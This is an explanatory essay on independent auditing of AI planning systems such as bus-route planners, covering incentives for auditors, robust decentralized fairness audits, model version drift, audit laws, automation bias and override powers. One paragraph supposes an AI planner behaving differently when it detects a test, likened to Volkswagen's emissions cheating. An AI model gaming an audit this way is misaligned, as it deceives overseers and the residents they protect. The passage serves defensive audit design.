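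The agency can still learn a lot by running its own auditor before it announces a plan, when the plan is easiest to fix. But the result shouldn't reassure residents of district B unless someone with no stake in the plan chose the criteria and the data.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested the effect of no longer letting plants choose their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants in polluting industries to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the customer.

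The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half at random for a new system that differed from the old one in several ways:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead allocated at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

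Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

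The new system combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. A city that copied only the central fund might get weaker results.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI audits, because the firm that configures and sells the auditing software still worries about losing customers. A city could keep a list of approved audit firms, draw one at random for each plan and pay it from a fund that the bus agency doesn't control. The random draw would help less if every firm on the list used the same language model, since their audits would then tend to miss the same harms.

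Checking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, because a technician can return to a chimney and measure it again, but nobody can measure the minutes lost under a bus plan that hasn't started. Before launch, the city could repeat a sample of the auditor's calculations and submit test plans with planted faults. The regulator in Gujarat could penalise plants that broke the limit, which gave them a reason to respond to an honest audit. With a bus plan, nobody would have to act on an auditor's flag unless a law or a contract required it.

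### What each level of access reveals

An honest auditor can find only the harms that its access allows it to see.

| What the auditor can use | Harms it can find | Harms it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final plan only | Cuts that show on the map or timetable, such as the closure of the cross-town line | Losses that depend on crowding, reliability or who travels where |
| Repeated queries to the planner | A pattern across many plans, such as less weight on one group's time | Errors in the agency's own records |
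| The data and the objective | Missing passengers, or an objective that counts only the average | Fairer plans that the planner found and discarded |
| The rejected alternatives | A loss that the city could have avoided at little cost | Losses that only a plan nobody considered would avoid |

An auditor at the first level can strengthen its audit by collecting its own data. For example, a residents' association with only the published timetable could interview cross-town passengers and work out how their journeys would change.

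Repeated queries can reveal how a planner weighs people's time, even if its owner keeps the objective secret. Suppose the auditor gives the planner a series of invented cities in which the two bus plans have the same effects on each district as before, but district B's share of the population varies. A planner that counts everyone's minutes equally will switch from Plan 1 to Plan 2 once B has more than 23% of the population. If it doesn't switch until B has 40%, it is counting a minute of a B resident's time 0.45 times as much as a minute of an A resident's.

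With the data and the objective, the auditor wouldn't need to infer the weight. It could also compare the trip records with B's population and notice that too few journeys start there. The rejected alternatives would show whether the planner had already found Plan 2.

Giving the auditor more access creates problems. Trip records can identify people, and a supplier may claim that its objective is a trade secret. The auditor also has to trust what the owner hands over. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) treats only the answers that auditors collect themselves as reliable, and disregards the audited company's documentation because auditors can't verify it. That rule would be too strict for a bus plan, since the auditor would lose the rejected alternatives, but the difficulty of verification is a good reason to check the agency's records against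 an outside source.

### How an unfair system can pass

An owner who wants a favorable audit result can exploit almost any gap in the audit. They can define groups so broadly that some members' gains hide others' losses, as district B's average hides what cross-town passengers lose. They can also show the auditor only rejected alternatives that are worse for B than Plan 1, which makes Plan 1 look like the fair choice.

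The owner can also make a system behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions tests. An AI planner could likewise apply a different objective to cities that are obviously artificial. Auditors can make this harder by using realistic cases and comparing the answers with plans the agency has adopted. Finally, the owner can change the system after the audit, as the lender could in Yan and Zhang's example.

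Some of this can happen without bad intentions. An agency that uses districts because its data come by district will hide the cross-town passengers as effectively as one that wants to hide them.

### Sharing the audit among many auditors

A city could depend less on any one auditor by using many. A hospital, a trade union and a residents' association each know different passengers, but they may not be allowed to share personal records. Biswas and colleagues designed a system called AUDITOPUS for this situation. Each auditor queries a language model with its own private cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases it tried from each of two groups, and the number in each group that received a positive decision. The auditors add up these counts to estimate the gap between the groups.

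Adding up the auditors' counts works better than averaging the gaps each auditor finds, because averaging gives an auditor with five passengers from B as much influence as one with 500. In the researchers' tests, when cases differed a lot between auditors, many auditors working alone found a gap in the wrong direction.

But false counts can easily distort the total. Suppose honest auditors survey 1,000 passengers from each district after Plan 1 starts and find that 200 in A and 300 in B lose more than five minutes. The gap is 10 percentage points. A dishonest auditor then claims to have surveyed another 500 passengers in B and found none who lost that much time. B's rate falls to 300 out of 1,500, or 20%, and the gap disappears. This claim is plausible because a group based in B might survey only B.

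Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness in an audit of a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic. With 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a real gap of 23 points appear small enough to count as fair. Discarding unusual reports isn't a good remedy, because an honest auditor who knows an overlooked group will also send unusual reports.

AUDITOPUS instead runs the audit in rounds, limits how many cases each auditor can add per round, and compares each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor's figures vary only by chance because it keeps drawing from the same set of cases, while a dishonest auditor must keep adjusting its figures to cancel out what the others find. The honest auditors give less weight to anyone whose figures are inconsistent in this way.

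The defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Nearly fair models were the hardest to protect because a small shift was enough to change the verdict.

The results depend on some generous assumptions. Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones, and that somebody approves each auditor so that one company can't join under several names. A city would therefore still need an approving body that the bus agency doesn't control. If none of the auditors surveys people who pay cash, the combined result will leave those people out too.

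### When an audit expires

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, argues that the findings of a language model audit can stop being true without anyone noticing, because the provider can change the model. Facchini had models from five providers act as venture-capital investors. Each read a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 queries in total.

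Four of the models came from the first round, in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to reach it. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

In every round, every model gave more money to founders from elite universities. Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to the whole class of models, while the evidence from an audit describes only one version. A warning that models of this kind favour elite universities would have stayed accurate all year, but the measured size of the effect would not.

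Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they gave less than they promised in both cases Facchini could check. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and labeling every response with the version that produced it.

Only one of the four models was still available under its old name, so the study can't show how often a model changes while keeping its name. But the other three disappeared within a year, which makes an annual audit look unsafe.

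Plan 1 is a fixed set of bus routes, so an audit of it is still valid after a provider updates the planner, although it can go out of date if people's travel changes. An audit of the planner's general behavior does go out of date after such an update. If the auditor runs on a model that somebody else serves, an update to that model also makes the auditor's measured error rates out of date, and the city would have to repeat the test with planted faults.

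A contract can at least require the supplier to tell the city about changes. San Jose, California, requires its suppliers to explain how their AI systems source and manage data. Its chief information officer told Kring-Schreifels (2026), in *The Race to Regulate*, that contracts also put the burden on suppliers if they change their AI strategy. The city could instead run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can replace it.

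### What the law requires

Few audit laws cover systems that plan bus routes or power grids. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known example of a compulsory AI audit, but it applies only to tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The employer commissions the audit, much as plants did in Gujarat. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

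In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced this law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks. The responsible department had received only two complaints, but Hoodline (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined. DCI Consulting says the department has agreed to most of the review's recommendations.

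New York's GUARD Act is more relevant to public planning because it applies to the city's own agencies. The council passed its three bills on 25 November 2025, and they are now Local Laws 188, 193 and 195, as intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* shows. They establish an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which must set minimum standards for agencies' use of AI and publish a list of the systems it has assessed. The office will assess tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action, according to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) says the standards will cover fairness testing and independent evaluation.

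The office has many tools to examine. New York's agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before, according to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Some do work similar to a planner's. One forecasts child-protection caseloads so that the city can decide how many social workers each borough needs. Another ranks families by their risk of needing a homeless shelter, to help distribute 100 housing vouchers.

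The office is part of the government whose tools it assesses, so its independence will depend on its budget, its leadership and whether it can stop an agency from using a tool. City & State (2025) counted the act as at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own algorithms. The act applies to city agencies, so it presumably doesn't cover route planning by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state body that runs New York's buses.

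The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess whether those systems comply with the law and to provide for human oversight. Its high-risk list includes systems that help decide who receives public benefits, and safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. The list probably doesn't cover software that redraws bus routes or a grid planner with no safety function. For most listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

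| Measure | What it covers | Would it lead to an audit of a bus planner? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | No |
| New York City's GUARD Act | Tools that city agencies use | Yes, if a city agency runs the planner |
| EU AI Act | A list of high-risk uses, with duties now postponed | Probably not, unless the planner has a listed function |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) | No |
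| California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors | No, though a city could use the register to find an auditor |

Most cities that want an independent audit of a plan will therefore have to require it themselves, through a local law or a contract with the planner's supplier.

### From a flag to a decision

Once the auditor flags Plan 1, it makes more sense for the city to have one named official respond, someone who can change or delay the plan, and to forbid the launch until she has replied. The team that prepared the plan will be tempted to defend its work, and if the flag goes to an adviser with no power over the timetable, nothing may happen.

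Her reply should give a reason that somebody else can check, such as "The auditor used last year's timetable", rather than an assurance like "We are confident in the forecast". She might also accept the flag and keep Plan 1 anyway, for example because Plan 2 needs drivers that the city can't hire. The record should then show that the city knew about the likely loss to district B and chose to accept it.

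The record also needs the versions of the planner and the auditor, the date of the data, the threshold, the baseline and the alternatives considered. Without the versions, nobody could later tell whether a changed result came from a changed plan or a changed model.

Residents may want to contest different parts of the decision. A passenger who pays cash can point out that the trip records leave her out, and the auditor can rerun its calculation with better data. Another resident may accept the data but object to the five-minute threshold, and that threshold is a matter for elected officials. A complaint form that offers only "report an error" would not suit the second resident.

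Two complaints in two years, in a city of more than eight million people, are poor evidence that New York's hiring tools were harmless, because people can't complain about a system they don't know about. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member behind the GUARD Act, told Kring-Schreifels that anyone who receives an unfavourable decision should know whether a tool was involved and how to appeal. But the summary of her bill mentions only complaints and corrective action, not individual appeals.

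An appeal would suit a refused benefit better than a bus plan, because residents of district B would not get a letter saying that the city has decided to lengthen their journeys. The city would have to announce the flag at the affected stops and give people time to respond before the routes change.

### Officials who defer and officials who stop listening

Having an official make the final decision helps only if she thinks for herself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that contradicted the instruments, about 65% of students followed it.

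The first result is more worrying for a city, because an official may stop looking for harm in plans that the auditor hasn't flagged. Suppose the auditor misses 20% of harmful plans. If officials catch half of those by reading the plans carefully, 10% of harmful plans get through. If they read less carefully and catch only a tenth, 18% do.

But public officials may defer less to automated advice than students in a flight simulator. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually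 wary of algorithms. The comparison also doesn't show whether people rely too much on both kinds of advice.

Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. If three-quarters of alarms were real, they responded to about three-quarters.

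In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the auditor flagged 215, and 37% of those flags were correct. If officials responded like the participants in the alarm experiment and investigated a random 37% of the flags, they would find about 30 of the 100 harmful plans, instead of the 80 they would find by investigating every flag. Officials could do better if each flag explained which group loses and why, because they could then pick the more convincing ones. The participants had little information beyond the alarms' reliability.

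New York's child-protection agency reviews cases in a way that avoids some of the deference. A model ranks about 50,000 investigations a year by the risk of severe harm to a child, and a quality team reviews about 3,000 of the highest-risk cases. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, the reviewers don't see the scores. They know that the model selected the case, but they have no number to agree with. A city could do the same with flagged plans, and mix in some unflagged ones so that reviewers can't tell which plans were flagged just from their being selected. Reviewing unflagged plans would also show how many harms the auditor misses.

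### What residents notice

If officials can't be relied on to notice a harm, the city might ask the public. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with no auditing experience can assess government AI systems. The abstract reports 110 participants, but the methods section reports 130 responses. Each person assessed up to three of 13 scenarios, such as an algorithm that decides who gets public housing, and said which groups each system might harm.

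In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers had identified as at risk. Participants chose from a list and could pick several groups, which made this easier. The average share of those groups that they found, 52%, is more useful because it means one volunteer would miss about half of what the researchers expected.

Some groups were much easier to overlook than others. Participants found at least 86% of the cases with risks related to race or national origin, but only 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. Amsterdam likewise overlooked full-time parents when it tested its welfare model.

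Asking more people should help. If each of five people independently had a 29% chance of mentioning parents, at least one would do so 82% of the time. Real volunteers would share some blind spots, so the true figure is probably lower. Including some parents among the five would be better.

The researchers also decided which groups counted as correct answers, so if a participant spotted a real risk the researchers had missed, that answer would have been marked wrong. The participants came from an online research platform and had no stake in the scenarios. Residents of district B would know more about their buses, but might also have stronger reasons to exaggerate. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving non-expert auditors a checklist of affected communities, though they didn't test whether it helps.

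### The power to stop a plan

Residents who notice a harm still need somebody to act on it. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes rules for pausing automated systems that run traffic signals, power grids and public buildings. Any resident could request a pause, and three bodies could order one:

| Who can order a pause | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
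| The engineer on duty | An immediate danger | 4 hours |
| A designated city official | A measure of fairness, access or service crosses its limit | 72 hours |
| A civic board with community members | A serious, persistent or systemic problem | 30 days |

During a pause, the system switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. Without a fallback, switching off a traffic system could be more dangerous than leaving it on. Each override also produces a public notice, a log and a report.

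One trigger is a disparity ratio, which divides a group's rate of harm by everyone else's. Mushkani suggests a limit of 1.2. In the earlier pilot survey, 30% of passengers in B and 20% in A lost more than five minutes, so the ratio was 1.5 and an official could have paused Plan 1. But that survey included only 50 passengers from B, and the confidence interval for the gap included zero. Without a minimum sample size or a significance test, a city using this trigger would keep pausing plans because of noise.

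Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations. In a power shortage, the original controller cut off customers with medical or accessibility needs at 5.61 times the rate of other customers, relative to their demand. The override lowered the ratio to 0.69 without changing the total power cut. In the traffic simulation, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds. In a community centre, the override kept older visitors warm for two more hours and raised the day's energy use by about 1%.

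These results show that the fallbacks can work, but the results partly reflect how the tests were designed. The original power controller used costs that put the protected customers at a disadvantage, and the fallback capped that disadvantage directly. All the data were synthetic. The simulations also applied the override automatically, so they couldn't test whether a civic board would notice a problem, agree on a response and withstand pressure from the operator. Mushkani consulted city staff and community organisations about the design, but they didn't endorse the numerical limits.

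A traffic signal can return to fixed timings within minutes, but restoring an old bus timetable may take weeks and is possible only if the agency still has the vehicles and drivers. A 30-day hold on Plan 1 would therefore be most useful before launch, while the old routes are still running. If the board wanted the power to reverse the plan later, the agency would have to keep enough buses and drivers in reserve during the trial, and the city would have to include that cost when comparing Plan 1 with Plan 2.
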